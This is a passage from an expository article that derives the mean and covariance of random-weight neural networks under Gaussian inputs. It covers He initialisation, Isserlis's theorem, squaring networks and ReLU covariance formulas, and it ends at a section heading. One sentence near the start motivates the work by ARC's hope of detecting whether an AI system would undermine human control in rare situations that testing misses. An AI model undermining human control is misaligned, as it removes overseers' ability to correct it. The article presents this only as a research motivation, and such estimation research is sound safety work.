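# Mean and Covariance of Random-Weight Neural Networks under Gaussian Inputs

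## What is being averaged: inputs, weights and moments

A feedforward neural network transforms a list of numbers by alternating between multiplying it by a matrix of weights and applying a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to each number separately. Before training, the weights are random, usually independent draws from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. With random weights and a random input, the output is random too. Its mean is the average value of each output number, and its covariance measures how much each number varies and how much the numbers vary together.

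For example, suppose a network's input is 256 independent numbers drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer multiplies this list by a 256-by-256 matrix of random weights and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. Seven more layers do the same, each with its own matrix. A ninth matrix then produces the output, again 256 numbers. One quantity of interest is the average of the first output number over random inputs, with the nine matrices held fixed.

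The 589,824 weights determine the answer, but computing such averages exactly is typically intractable, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, and the usual approach is to run the network many times. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they work, opened a public contest in June 2026 for better estimates on nearly the same network (the contest leaves out the ninth matrix). ARC hopes eventually to answer questions about trained AI systems, such as whether a system would undermine human control in an unusual situation that testing might miss.

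### The network and its weights

Wu and colleagues write the network as

M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ( W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ( W⁽²⁾ φ( W⁽¹⁾ x ) ) … )

Here x is the input, a vector of n numbers, and φ is the activation function. The width n is the number of units in a layer, and the depth L is the number of hidden layers. Each of the L + 1 weight matrices is n by n, and no activation function follows the last one. The activation function is applied to numbers called preactivations, and its outputs are called activations. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each preactivation, but this one does not. This kind of network is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The default activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

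The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This choice, He initialisation, comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, who wanted a starting point from which very deep ReLU networks would train. The calculation behind it is short. Take one preactivation, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, hold the incoming activations x₁, …, xₙ fixed, and give the weights mean 0 and variance s². The cross terms average to zero, so

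E[y²] = s²(x₁² + … + xₙ²) = n s² q,

where q is the mean squared activation of the layer below. Because y is symmetric around zero, ReLU removes exactly half of its mean square: E[max(y, 0)²] = ½ E[y²]. The next layer therefore has an expected mean squared activation of ½ n s² q, and this equals q only if s² = 2/n.

In the original derivation, He and colleagues assumed that the activations within a layer are independent. That assumption is unnecessary when the activations are held fixed, as above. The result then holds on average over the weights, for any input and any width.

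Errors in the weight variance compound with depth. If each layer scales the signal by β, then L layers scale it by βᴸ. The older Xavier initialisation, derived for linear activations, uses a variance of 1/n. In a ReLU network, this halves the signal's mean square at every layer, leaving about a billionth of it after 30 layers. He et al. found that a 22-layer network still trained with variance 1/n, but a 30-layer network stalled completely with 1/n and converged with 2/n.

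For standard Gaussian input, the mean squared activation is 1 at the input and stays 1 through the layers. Every preactivation and every output has a mean square of 2, averaged over both inputs and weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives the variance of the outputs as "around 1", which is consistent because part of the mean square of 2 comes from each network's mean output, which the variance excludes.

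### Two averages

The smallest possible case already separates the two averages. Let the network have one hidden unit, so that n = 1 and L = 1:

f(x) = v · max(wx, 0),

with both w and v drawn from a Gaussian of variance 2.

Suppose the draw gives w = 1.5 and v = 0.8, and these weights stay fixed while x varies as a standard Gaussian. The mean of max(z, 0) for a standard Gaussian z is 1/√(2π), about 0.399, so the average output is v|w|/√(2π), or 0.479. With v = −0.8 instead, it would be −0.479. Physicists call this average over inputs quenched because the weights are frozen.

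If we now fix the input at x = 1 and average over random draws of the weights, the mean output is exactly 0, because v is distributed symmetrically around zero and is independent of w. The same is true at every other input. This is the average over weights, or the annealed average. The argument needs only a final matrix whose distribution is symmetric around zero, so it also covers the full-sized network. Using the average over weights to predict the mean output of a particular nine-matrix network would therefore always give zero, which is almost always wrong.

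Most of the theory of random networks concerns averages over weights. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, note that the randomness there comes "entirely from the parameters and not from the inputs". Wu and colleagues' estimators instead take the weights of one particular network and estimate that network's average over inputs. To score an estimator, they then average its squared error over many draws of the weights.

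The law of total variance connects the two. The variance of an output over inputs and weights together splits into two parts:

Var[f] = E[ Var(f | weights) ] + Var[ E(f | weights) ]

The total variance is the variance over inputs within a network, averaged over networks, plus the variance of the mean output across networks. In the one-unit example, E(f² | weights) is v²w²/2 and the squared mean given the weights is v²w²/(2π). Since v²w² averages 2 × 2 = 4, the total variance is 2. Differences in the mean across networks contribute 4/(2π) ≈ 0.64, and variation over inputs contributes the remaining 1.36.

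### Moments, cumulants and Isserlis's theorem

A moment is the expectation of a product, such as E[ab] or E[a²b²]. The covariance of a and b is Cov(a, b) = E[ab] − E[a]E[b], and the variance is the covariance of a variable with itself. If a vector has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying it by a matrix W gives a vector with mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ, whatever the distribution. This makes the linear layers easy to handle, but the activation functions are harder because the mean of max(z, 0) depends on the whole distribution of z.

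Cumulants describe the part of a distribution that the mean and covariance leave out. Their definition runs through partitions: the moment E[X₁ ⋯ Xₖ] is a sum over all ways of splitting the k variables into groups, and each split contributes the product of one cumulant per group. For one variable this gives E[a] = κ(a), so the first cumulant is the mean. For two it gives

E[ab] = κ(a, b) + κ(a)κ(b),

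so the second cumulant is the covariance. For three variables there are five splits, and solving for the new term gives the third cumulant, E[(a − E[a])(b − E[b])(c − E[c])], which for a single variable measures lopsidedness. For a Gaussian, every cumulant from the third on is zero.

A single ReLU breaks that property. If z is a standard Gaussian, max(z, 0) has mean 0.399, variance 0.341 and third cumulant 0.326. The next matrix sums many such activations, which makes the distribution closer to Gaussian when the layer is wide, but not exactly Gaussian. Cumulant propagation, the method of Wu and colleagues, tracks the remaining deviation.

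While the variables are still Gaussian, all their moments follow from their covariances. Leon Isserlis proved this in 1918, and physicists call the result Wick's theorem. For jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, the expectation of a product is a sum over all ways of pairing the factors, where each pairing contributes the product of its pairs' covariances. Four factors have 3 pairings, six have 15 and eight have 105. A product of an odd number of factors has expectation zero.

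The case of four variables, the fourth-moment identity, takes a few lines to derive. Let a, b, c and d be jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and let s = t₁a + t₂b + t₃c + t₄d for arbitrary numbers t₁, …, t₄. Then s is Gaussian with mean zero, and completing the square in the Gaussian integral gives

E[eˢ] = exp( ½ E[s²] ).

Both sides are power series in t₁, …, t₄, so the coefficients of t₁t₂t₃t₄ must agree. On the left, this product arises only from E[s⁴]/4!. Expanding s⁴ yields abcd in 4! different orders, which cancels the denominator and leaves E[abcd]. On the right, it arises only from the quadratic term of the exponential, ½(½E[s²])². Inside the bracket, the coefficient of t₁t₂ is E[ab] and that of t₃t₄ is E[cd]. Squaring the bracket produces E[ab]E[cd] twice, and the ½ in front removes the doubling. The same happens for the other two pairings, so

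E[abcd] = E[ab]E[cd] + E[ac]E[bd] + E[ad]E[bc].

The same formula implies that the higher cumulants vanish. Cumulants are the coefficients in the expansion of log E[eˢ], and for a Gaussian this logarithm is ½E[s²], which has no terms beyond second order.

Two checks are useful later. Setting all four variables equal to a standard Gaussian z makes each pairing contribute 1, so E[z⁴] = 3. For two Gaussians a and b of unit variance and correlation r, the factors a, a, b, b pair up as (aa)(bb) once and as (ab)(ab) twice, so

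E[a²b²] = 1 + 2r².

At r = 0, E[a²b²] is 1, because a² and b² are then independent and each has mean 1. At r = 1 it is 3 again. Subtracting E[a²]E[b²] = 1 leaves Cov(a², b²) = 2r², which is positive whether r is positive or negative.

The theorem applies to whichever quantities are Gaussian. When the weights are fixed, these are the inputs and therefore the first-layer preactivations. When the input is fixed, they are the weights, and Bahri and colleagues use the theorem in this case to track how random finite-width networks depart from Gaussian behaviour. The theorem covers only polynomials, so ReLU must first be expanded as a sum of polynomials, with coefficients called Hermite coefficients.

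### Three senses of a stable output

"Stable" can mean three things here, and a network may be stable in one sense and unstable in another.

A given network is stable over inputs if its output varies little as the random input changes. The variance over inputs, Var(f | weights), measures this variation for a single output number, and the covariance matrix over inputs measures it for the whole output. For the one-unit network with w = 1.5 and v = 0.8, the variance is 0.49.

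Stability over initialisations means that one draw of the weights gives much the same result as another. It is measured by the variance of some quantity over the weights, and that quantity has to be specified. One candidate is the output at a given input x, which has variance 2x² in the one-unit example. Another is the mean output over inputs, which has variance 0.64 in the same example.

A network is stable under perturbation if a slight change to the input changes the output only slightly. The standard analysis, set out in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), uses a Taylor expansion. For a small change ε, f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Jε, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. If ε consists of independent noise of variance σ², the expected squared change in the output is about σ² times the sum of the squared entries of J, so the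 norm of J is the natural measure of stability. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, used this norm on trained networks and found them more robust near the training data than elsewhere.

Under He initialisation, each of the L + 1 matrices doubles the expected squared length of a small change, and each of the L ReLU layers halves it, because on average half the units are switched off. These factors multiply to 2 at any depth, so on average over weights a small perturbation neither explodes nor dies out. He and colleagues reached the same condition on the weights by following gradients backwards through the network. An individual deep network may behave differently from this average.

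One inequality ties perturbations to variation over inputs. For a standard Gaussian input X and a differentiable function f, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses to bound the variation of a hidden layer, reads

Var f(X) ≤ E[ ‖∇f(X)‖² ].

If the input has covariance Σ, the right-hand side becomes E[⟨∇f, Σ∇f⟩], as in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (2023). The bound still holds for ReLU despite its kink. In the one-unit example, the mean squared slope is v²w²/2 = 0.72, which is above the variance of 0.49. The bound implies that a function with small slopes everywhere varies little over random inputs. The converse is false, since 0.01 · sin(10,000x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01 but its slope reaches 100.

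For perturbations that are not tiny, the covariance between the outputs for an input and for its altered copy is a better guide than the Jacobian, and here the choice of average can reverse the conclusion. Jonasson (2026), in *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks*, studied wide, deep networks whose inputs are strings of +1s and −1s and whose activation function returns only the sign of its argument. Their weights are standard Gaussians, and each unit has a random bias of variance cn. For a given network the covariance over inputs tends to zero as the width grows, even if the perturbation flips only two entries of the string. With the weights random as well, the covariance tends instead to 1 − 2v, where v solves

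v = (2/π) arcsin √( v/(1 + c) ).

For c = 1 this gives v ≈ 0.21 and a covariance of about 0.58.

The 0.58 comes entirely from differences between the networks' mean outputs, since some networks output +1 for most inputs and others output −1. An input and its perturbed copy produce the same output about 79% of the time, but so do two unrelated inputs from a broad distribution. Beyond the network's general leaning, the output for the original input carries almost no information about the output for the perturbed one. Someone who saw only the covariance over inputs and weights together would therefore wrongly take these networks to be fairly robust to noise. The theorem requires a depth that grows faster than log log n and no faster than an exponential in √n, along with a mild condition on how inputs and perturbations correlate.

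### Monte Carlo sampling as the baseline

The obvious baseline for any formula for the mean output is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing N random inputs, running the network on each and averaging the results. This estimate is unbiased and needs no assumption about the weights, so it works on trained networks as well as random ones.

If one run has variance σ² over inputs, the average of N independent runs has variance σ²/N, which is the mean squared error of the sampling estimate. Wu and colleagues divide the mean squared error by σ² to get the variance-normalised error, which for sampling with N inputs is exactly 1/N, whatever the network. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it falls only as 1/√N, and each further decimal digit requires a hundred times as many runs.

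A run consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, each of which takes about n² multiplications and as many additions. At constant depth, a mean squared error of order ε² requires about 1/ε² runs, or on the order of n²/ε² operations. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, the documentation for ARC's contest, gives figures for width 256 and depth 8, where one run takes about a million floating-point operations and 1% accuracy takes roughly 10,000 runs, or 10 billion operations. Wu and colleagues used 2³⁴ samples (about 17 billion) per network to obtain reference values for their experiments.

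Sampling also estimates covariances, and the fourth-moment identity gives the error. For two zero-mean Gaussian preactivations a and b with unit variance and correlation r, the product ab has variance E[a²b²] − r² = 1 + r², so averaging ab over N runs estimates r with a mean squared error of (1 + r²)/N. This makes small correlations hard to detect. With 10,000 runs, the typical error is 0.01, which is as large as a true correlation of 0.01.

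Rare events are even harder to estimate by sampling. If an event has probability p, estimating p from N samples gives a mean squared error of about p/N, while guessing zero gives a squared error of p². Wu and colleagues note that guessing zero is therefore more accurate when p is below 1/N.

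## A network with squaring units, solved exactly

Isserlis's theorem covers only polynomials, so the easiest network to solve exactly is one whose activation function is a polynomial. The simplest nonlinear choice is the square, φ(z) = z². With one hidden layer of squaring units, output number i is

yᵢ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ (wₖ·x)²,

where x is a standard Gaussian input, wₖ is the vector of weights into hidden unit k, and Aᵢₖ is the weight from that unit to output i. The weights stay fixed at first, so all averages are over inputs.

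Theorists mostly use squaring networks as a tractable model, but a close relative has practical uses. A bilinear unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input, (w·x)(v·x). *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) confirms an earlier finding that layers of such units outperform ordinary ReLU layers in language models. Since

(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)²,

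a bilinear unit is equivalent to two squaring units with output weights ¼ and −¼, and the formulas below apply to it too.

### The mean and covariance

Write hₖ = wₖ·x for the preactivation of hidden unit k. The preactivations are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and E[hₖhₗ] = wₖ·wₗ because the entries of x are independent with variance 1. In particular E[hₖ²] = |wₖ|², which gives the mean output:

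E[yᵢ] = Σₖ Aᵢₖ |wₖ|².

For the covariance, apply the fourth-moment identity to the four factors hₖ, hₖ, hₗ, hₗ:

E[hₖ²hₗ²] = |wₖ|²|wₗ|² + 2(wₖ·wₗ)².

The first term on the right is the product of the two means. Subtracting it leaves Cov(hₖ², hₗ²) = 2(wₖ·wₗ)², and summing over the hidden units gives

Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 Σₖₗ Aᵢₖ Aⱼₗ (wₖ·wₗ)².

Both formulas are exact at any width. The covariance between two squared units is never negative, so two outputs can have a negative covariance only if some of the output weights are negative.

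The formulas also take little computation. In a network with n inputs, n hidden units and n outputs, computing all the means takes about as many operations as running the network once. To get the covariances, we compute the matrix of dot products wₖ·wₗ, square each entry, and multiply by A on the left and its transpose on the right. These three matrix products take about as many operations as 1.5n runs.

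### Quadratic forms and traces

Each output is a quadratic form in the input:

yᵢ = xᵀSᵢx, with Sᵢ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ wₖwₖᵀ.

The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. Since tr(wₖwₖᵀ) = |wₖ|² and tr(wₖwₖᵀwₗwₗᵀ) = (wₖ·wₗ)², the two results become

E[yᵢ] = tr(Sᵢ) and Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 tr(SᵢSⱼ).

*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) uses the same representation and finds that E[yᵢyⱼ] is proportional to 2 tr(SᵢSⱼ) + tr(Sᵢ)tr(Sⱼ). For standard Gaussian input the constant of proportionality is 1, and subtracting the product of the means gives the covariance above.

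Most published uses of the formula measure how far apart two networks are. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, compared a "teacher" network with a "student" trained to imitate it. If D is the difference between their matrices, the expected squared difference between their outputs is tr(D)² + 2 tr(D²). Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, derived the same expression (up to a factor of ½) from Wick's theorem. They could then follow the student's training by tracking its matrix instead of its individual weights.

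If the input has mean μ and covariance Σ, write x = μ + z, so that

yᵢ = μᵀSᵢμ + 2μᵀSᵢz + zᵀSᵢz.

The first term is constant and only shifts the mean. The second is Gaussian and adds to the covariance. Its covariance with the third term involves a product of three zero-mean Gaussians, which has expectation zero. The result is

E[yᵢ] = tr(SᵢΣ) + μᵀSᵢμ,

Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 tr(SᵢΣSⱼΣ) + 4 μᵀSᵢΣSⱼμ.

Kan's *From Moments of Sum to Moments of Product* gives a recursion that extends this to every higher moment of a single quadratic form.

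### An example with two hidden units

Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and output weights 1 and −1. Both weight vectors have length 1, so the mean is 1 − 1 = 0. Their dot product is 0.6, and its square is 0.36. The variance is therefore

2(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.36) = 2.56.

To check this with the trace formula, compute

S = w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ = [ 0.64, −0.48 ; −0.48, −0.64 ].

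The trace of S is 0. Because S is symmetric, tr(S²) is the sum of its squared entries, 0.4096 + 0.2304 + 0.2304 + 0.4096 = 1.28, so 2 tr(S²) = 2.56.

The network's output also factors as ((w₁ − w₂)·x)((w₁ + w₂)·x). The vectors w₁ − w₂ and w₁ + w₂ are perpendicular, with squared lengths 0.8 and 3.2, so the output is 1.6pq, where p and q are independent standard Gaussians. Its variance is 1.6² = 2.56, as before.

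Shifting the input mean away from zero increases the variance of this output. Since S² is 0.64 times the identity matrix, a mean of length 1 in any direction adds 4 × 0.64 = 2.56, which doubles the variance. The mean output then lies between −0.8 and 0.8, depending on the direction of the shift.

The variance formula requires a Gaussian input, whereas the mean depends only on the input's mean and covariance. For independent inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment μ₄, Gamarnik and colleagues derived a correction that adds (μ₄ − 3) times the sum of the squared diagonal entries of S to the variance. If each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then μ₄ = 1 and the variance falls from 2.56 to 0.92. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses a version of the fourth-moment identity with a different denominator, which gives a variance of 1.28 for a circle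 of radius √2. All three input distributions have the same mean and covariance, but the largest output variance is almost three times the smallest.

### Random weights

Now let the network have n inputs, n hidden units and n outputs, with every weight drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The results in this subsection are derived from the formulas above rather than taken from published work.

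The fourth moment of a Gaussian with variance 1/n is 3/n², so

E[|wₖ|⁴] = n · 3/n² + n(n − 1) · 1/n² = 1 + 2/n.

Let mᵢ be the mean of output i over inputs, for one draw of the weights. Squaring mᵢ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ|wₖ|² and averaging over the output weights removes every cross term and gives each remaining term a factor of 1/n. The same happens to the variance over inputs. Therefore

E[mᵢ²] = 1 + 2/n and E[Var(yᵢ | weights)] = 2(1 + 2/n).

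The squared mean is about 1 and the variance over inputs is about 2, so the mean squared output is about 3. About a third of this comes from the mean, which is the same for every input. On average over the weights, this share is exactly one third at any width.

Individual networks vary a lot around that average. In a wide network, mᵢ is approximately standard Gaussian across draws of the weights, and the constant's share of the mean squared output is about mᵢ²/(mᵢ² + 2). This share has a median of 19%, but it is roughly two thirds or more for about one output in twenty. The variance over inputs changes much less between draws. At width 256, it averages 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.18.

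The constant arises because squares are never negative. Each squared hidden unit has mean |wₖ|², which is close to 1, so mᵢ is close to the sum of the output weights. Subtracting 1 from every squared unit would remove almost all of mᵢ, reducing the average of mᵢ² to 2/n, or 0.008 at width 256.

The covariance between two different outputs averages to zero over the weights, since the sign of either output is equally likely to be flipped. Its typical size comes from its mean square. Averaging over the output weights gives

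E[Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)²] = (4/n²) Σₖₗ E[(wₖ·wₗ)⁴].

The n terms with k = l are each about 1 and together contribute 4/n. The remaining n(n − 1) terms are each about 3/n² and contribute only about 12/n² in total. The typical covariance is therefore about 2/√n, and dividing by the variance of 2 gives a typical correlation of 1/√n. At width 256 these are 0.125 and 0.0625, and quadrupling the width halves both.

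Each of these covariances is small, but every output has n − 1 of them, one with each other output. Their squares add up to about 4, the same as the square of the output's own variance. Ignoring them is unsafe when analyzing a later layer that combines all the outputs.

Estimating a correlation from N samples gives an error of about 1/√N, which is as large as the typical correlation when N equals the width n. At width 256, the exact formula takes as much computation as 384 runs of the network. Using those 384 runs as samples instead would give an error of 0.05, when the typical correlation is only 0.06.

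Stability under perturbation has an exact answer too. Add independent Gaussian noise ε of variance σ² to each input. The output changes by 2xᵀSε + εᵀSε, and the two parts are uncorrelated, so the expected squared change is

2σ² Var(y) + σ⁴ E[y²].

For a typical random network this is 4σ² + 3σ⁴. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore changes the output by about 0.2, while the output's standard deviation over inputs is 1.4. The gradient of the output is 2Sx, and its mean squared length is 4 tr(S²). The Gaussian Poincaré inequality uses this mean squared length as an upper bound on the variance, so for a squaring network the bound is exactly twice the true variance, regardless of the weights.

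### Why exactness does not scale with depth

The same formulas fail at the second squaring layer because the outputs of the first are not Gaussian. In the two-unit example the output is y = 1.6pq. If another unit squares it, the mean of y² is 2.56, which matches the formula. To get the variance of y², we subtract 2.56² from E[y⁴] = 1.6⁴ × 3 × 3 = 58.98, which leaves 52.4. The Gaussian formula would give 2 × 2.56² = 13.1, which is too small by a factor of four.

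*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) traces this kind of error for the activation function z + αz². The mean activation depends only on the preactivations' mean and covariance, but the covariance of the activations also depends on the preactivations' third and fourth moments. The problem is smaller in wide networks. The excess kurtosis, which compares the fourth moment with that of a Gaussian, is 6 in the two-unit example and about 60/n in a wide random network of width n, or 0.23 at width 256.

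To remain exact, the calculation has to expand the whole network as a polynomial in the Gaussian input. Each squaring layer doubles the polynomial's degree, and the covariance involves a product of two outputs, which doubles it again. A product of s Gaussian factors has 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (s − 1) pairings.

| Squaring layers | Degree of each output | Gaussian factors in E[yᵢyⱼ] | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
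| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 105 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 2,027,025 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |

Subtracting the product of the means cancels only 1 of the 3 pairings for one layer, 9 of the 105 for two layers and 11,025 of the 2,027,025 for three.

Many pairings have the same value, so grouping them saves work. *The moments of products of quadratic forms in normal variables* (Magnus, 1978) derives the expectation of a product of any number of quadratic forms. For the two-layer case, which has four forms, Kan counts 17 distinct terms in place of 105 pairings. The same counting method gives 18,155 terms for the three-layer case, which has eight forms, and 171,453,343 for twelve forms.

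Kan found a method that takes less computation, based on the same trick that turns a bilinear unit into two squaring units. It rewrites a product of Gaussians as a combination of powers of their sums, and each sum is a single Gaussian whose moments are known. A product of s different factors then needs at most 2ˢ⁻¹ terms. This limit is 32,768 for three squaring layers, but still about two billion for four.

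All this computation is for only one expectation. With three squaring layers, each output covariance is a sum over every choice of four units in the second hidden layer. At width 256, the sum has about 4.3 billion terms, each with its own expectation of sixteen Gaussian factors.

Exact expansions therefore remain most useful for shallow networks. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (2026), for example, uses Isserlis's theorem to evaluate training gradients averaged over Gaussian inputs. *On the asymptotics of wide networks with polynomial activations* (2020) instead fixes the inputs and applies the theorem to the weights, to study how deep polynomial networks behave at large width. Wu and colleagues' method for fixed weights organises the pairings into diagrams and keeps only some of them, which makes it approximate but lets it handle deeper networks.

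## One hidden layer of ReLU units: exact mean and covariance

Replacing the squares of the previous network with ReLUs gives

yᵢ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ max(hₖ, 0), with hₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ,

where bₖ is an optional bias. The weights are again fixed and the input is Gaussian, so the preactivations hₖ are still jointly Gaussian. Isserlis's theorem no longer settles the matter directly, because max(h, 0) is not a polynomial. But each output is still a weighted sum of hidden units, so its mean and covariance follow from two ingredients: the mean of each rectified unit and the covariance of each pair.

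### One unit

Let the preactivation z have mean m and standard deviation s, and write z = m + su, where u is a standard Gaussian. Two functions come up throughout. Φ(u) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below u, and g(u) = e^(−u²/2)/√(2π) is its density. (Textbooks usually write φ for the density, but here φ is the activation function.)

The unit is on when u > −m/s, which happens with probability Φ(m/s). Its mean output is the integral of (m + su)g(u) over that range. The first part contributes mΦ(m/s). For the second, g′(u) = −u g(u), so the integral of u g(u) from −m/s upwards is simply g(m/s). Together,

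E[max(z, 0)] = mΦ(m/s) + s g(m/s).

The second moment needs one more integral. Integrating by parts, u²g(u) over the same range gives Φ(m/s) − (m/s)g(m/s), and collecting terms yields

E[max(z, 0)²] = (m² + s²)Φ(m/s) + m s g(m/s).

The variance is the second moment minus the squared mean. When m = 0 and s = 1, the mean is 0.399 and the variance is 0.341, the values quoted earlier.

The derivative of the mean output with respect to m is Φ(m/s), since the other terms cancel. A small increase in the preactivation raises the output by the same amount when the unit is on and has no effect when it is off, so the mean output rises by that amount times Φ(m/s), the probability that the unit is on.

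Frey and Hinton (1998) introduced these formulas to neural network research in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*. They needed the output mean and variance of units with Gaussian inputs to train generative models of images. They did not need covariances because their approximation treated the hidden units as independent.

### Two units with zero mean

The covariance of two rectified units is harder, and the most useful tool for it is Stein's identity. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian and X has mean zero, then for any reasonably smooth function f,

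E[X f(Y)] = Cov(X, Y) E[f′(Y)].

When X and Y are the same standard Gaussian, this is integration by parts with g′(u) = −u g(u). The general case follows by splitting X into a multiple of Y and a remainder independent of Y, which averages to zero. If f depends on several Gaussian variables, the right-hand side is a sum of one such term per variable. Applying that version to E[a · bcd] gives the three terms of the fourth-moment identity.

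Stein's identity also shows how an expectation changes with a correlation. Let a and b be standard Gaussians with correlation ρ, and write b = ρa + √(1 − ρ²) c, with c independent of a. Differentiating E[f(a)q(b)] with respect to ρ produces one term with a factor a and one with a factor c. Stein's identity removes both factors, the second derivatives of q cancel, and what remains is Price's theorem:

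d/dρ E[f(a)q(b)] = E[f′(a)q′(b)].

*Network Moments* (Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) uses an extension of this theorem to find the covariance of two ReLUs. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the right-hand side is the probability that both units are on.

The probability that both units are on follows from plane geometry. We can write a and b as the dot products of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian vector with two unit vectors at an angle θ, where cos θ = ρ. The Gaussian vector points in a uniformly random direction. Each ReLU is on for a half-circle of directions, and the two half-circles overlap in an arc of π − θ, so both are on with probability (π − θ)/(2π).

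It remains to integrate over ρ. At ρ = −1 the two units are never on together, so the expected product starts from zero there. Integrating up to the actual correlation gives

E[max(a, 0) max(b, 0)] = (1/2π) [ sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ].

If a and b have standard deviations other than 1, the right-hand side is multiplied by both standard deviations. This is called the arc-cosine formula, named after the angle θ = arccos ρ.

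*Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (Cho and Saul, 2009) derives this formula by averaging over random weights instead of random inputs. It holds two inputs fixed and lets the number of hidden units go to infinity, so θ is the angle between the inputs. Here the input is random, and θ is the angle between the weight vectors of two hidden units. Both averages give the same integral because the dot product w·x is symmetric in w and x. (Cho and Saul's kernel is twice the expectation above.) Theories of very wide networks use the formula in Cho and Saul's sense, to track the correlation between two inputs through the layers.

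At a correlation of 0.5, θ is 60 degrees and the expected product is 0.3045. Subtracting the product of the two means, 1/(2π) = 0.1592, leaves a covariance of 0.1453. At a correlation of −0.5, the covariance is −0.1047, which is smaller in magnitude because a ReLU sets negative values to zero. The covariance of squaring units does not depend on the sign of the correlation.

### Hermite coefficients and the covariance series

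The derivation above relied on the shape of the ReLU and on zero means. A more general method splits the activation function into polynomials that do not interfere with one another. These are the Hermite polynomials, the first few of which are

He₀(u) = 1, He₁(u) = u, He₂(u) = u² − 1, He₃(u) = u³ − 3u, He₄(u) = u⁴ − 6u² + 3.

In general, they are the coefficients in the expansion

exp(tu − t²/2) = Σₖ tᵏ Heₖ(u)/k!

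To see why they are convenient, take standard Gaussians u and v with correlation ρ. Multiply this series for u by the same series for v, with r in place of t, and take the expectation. By the rule E[eˢ] = exp(½E[s²]), the left-hand side becomes exp(ρtr), which contains only equal powers of t and r. Matching coefficients gives

E[Heⱼ(u) Heₖ(v)] = k! ρᵏ if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

Polynomials of different degrees are therefore uncorrelated, and a polynomial of degree k turns a correlation of ρ into one of ρᵏ.

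Now expand an activation function φ for a preactivation z with mean m and standard deviation s. In the convention of Wu and colleagues,

φ(z) = Σₖ (1/k!) cₖ sᵏ Heₖ((z − m)/s), where cₖ = E[ φ(z) Heₖ((z − m)/s) ] / sᵏ.

The numbers cₖ are the Hermite coefficients. (Some authors include the 1/k! in the coefficient.) Writing this expansion for two units a and b, multiplying and taking the expectation leaves only the terms of equal degree. The term with k = 0 is the product of the two means, and removing it gives the covariance:

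Cov(φ(a), φ(b)) = Σₖ (1/k!) cₖ(a) cₖ(b) Cov(a, b)ᵏ, summed from k = 1.

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, proved this differently, using Fourier transforms. They define the coefficient cₖ as the k-th derivative of the mean output with respect to m. The two definitions agree because differentiating a Gaussian density k times with respect to its mean multiplies it by Heₖ((z − m)/s)/sᵏ.

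Their version makes the coefficients easy to find, since one only has to keep differentiating the formula for a single unit. For ReLU, c₁ = Φ(m/s) and c₂ = g(m/s)/s, and every coefficient from the second on is

cₖ = (−1)ᵏ Heₖ₋₂(m/s) g(m/s) / sᵏ⁻¹.

For the squaring unit with zero mean, c₂ = 2 is the only nonzero coefficient after c₀. The series therefore has one term, ½ · 2 · 2 · Cov(a, b)² = 2 Cov(a, b)², which matches the result from the fourth-moment identity.

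For ReLUs whose inputs have zero mean and unit variance, c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 0.399, c₃ = 0 and c₄ = −0.399. With a correlation of 0.5, the partial sums of the series are as follows.

| Degree k | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ × ½ × 0.5 = 0.1250 | 0.1250 |
| 2 | 0.1592 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.0199 | 0.1449 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1449 |
| 4 | 0.1592 × 0.0625 / 24 = 0.0004 | 0.1453 |

Stopping at degree 4 leaves an error of about 0.00004. For the variance of a single unit, where the correlation is 1, the same cut-off gives 0.336 instead of 0.341. This error is more than a hundred times as large because the powers of ρ no longer shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore compute Gaussian variances exactly and use the truncated series for pairs of different units. In a wide random network, the covariances of such pairs are typically of order 1/√n, so each further term is much smaller than the last.

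### Units with non-zero means

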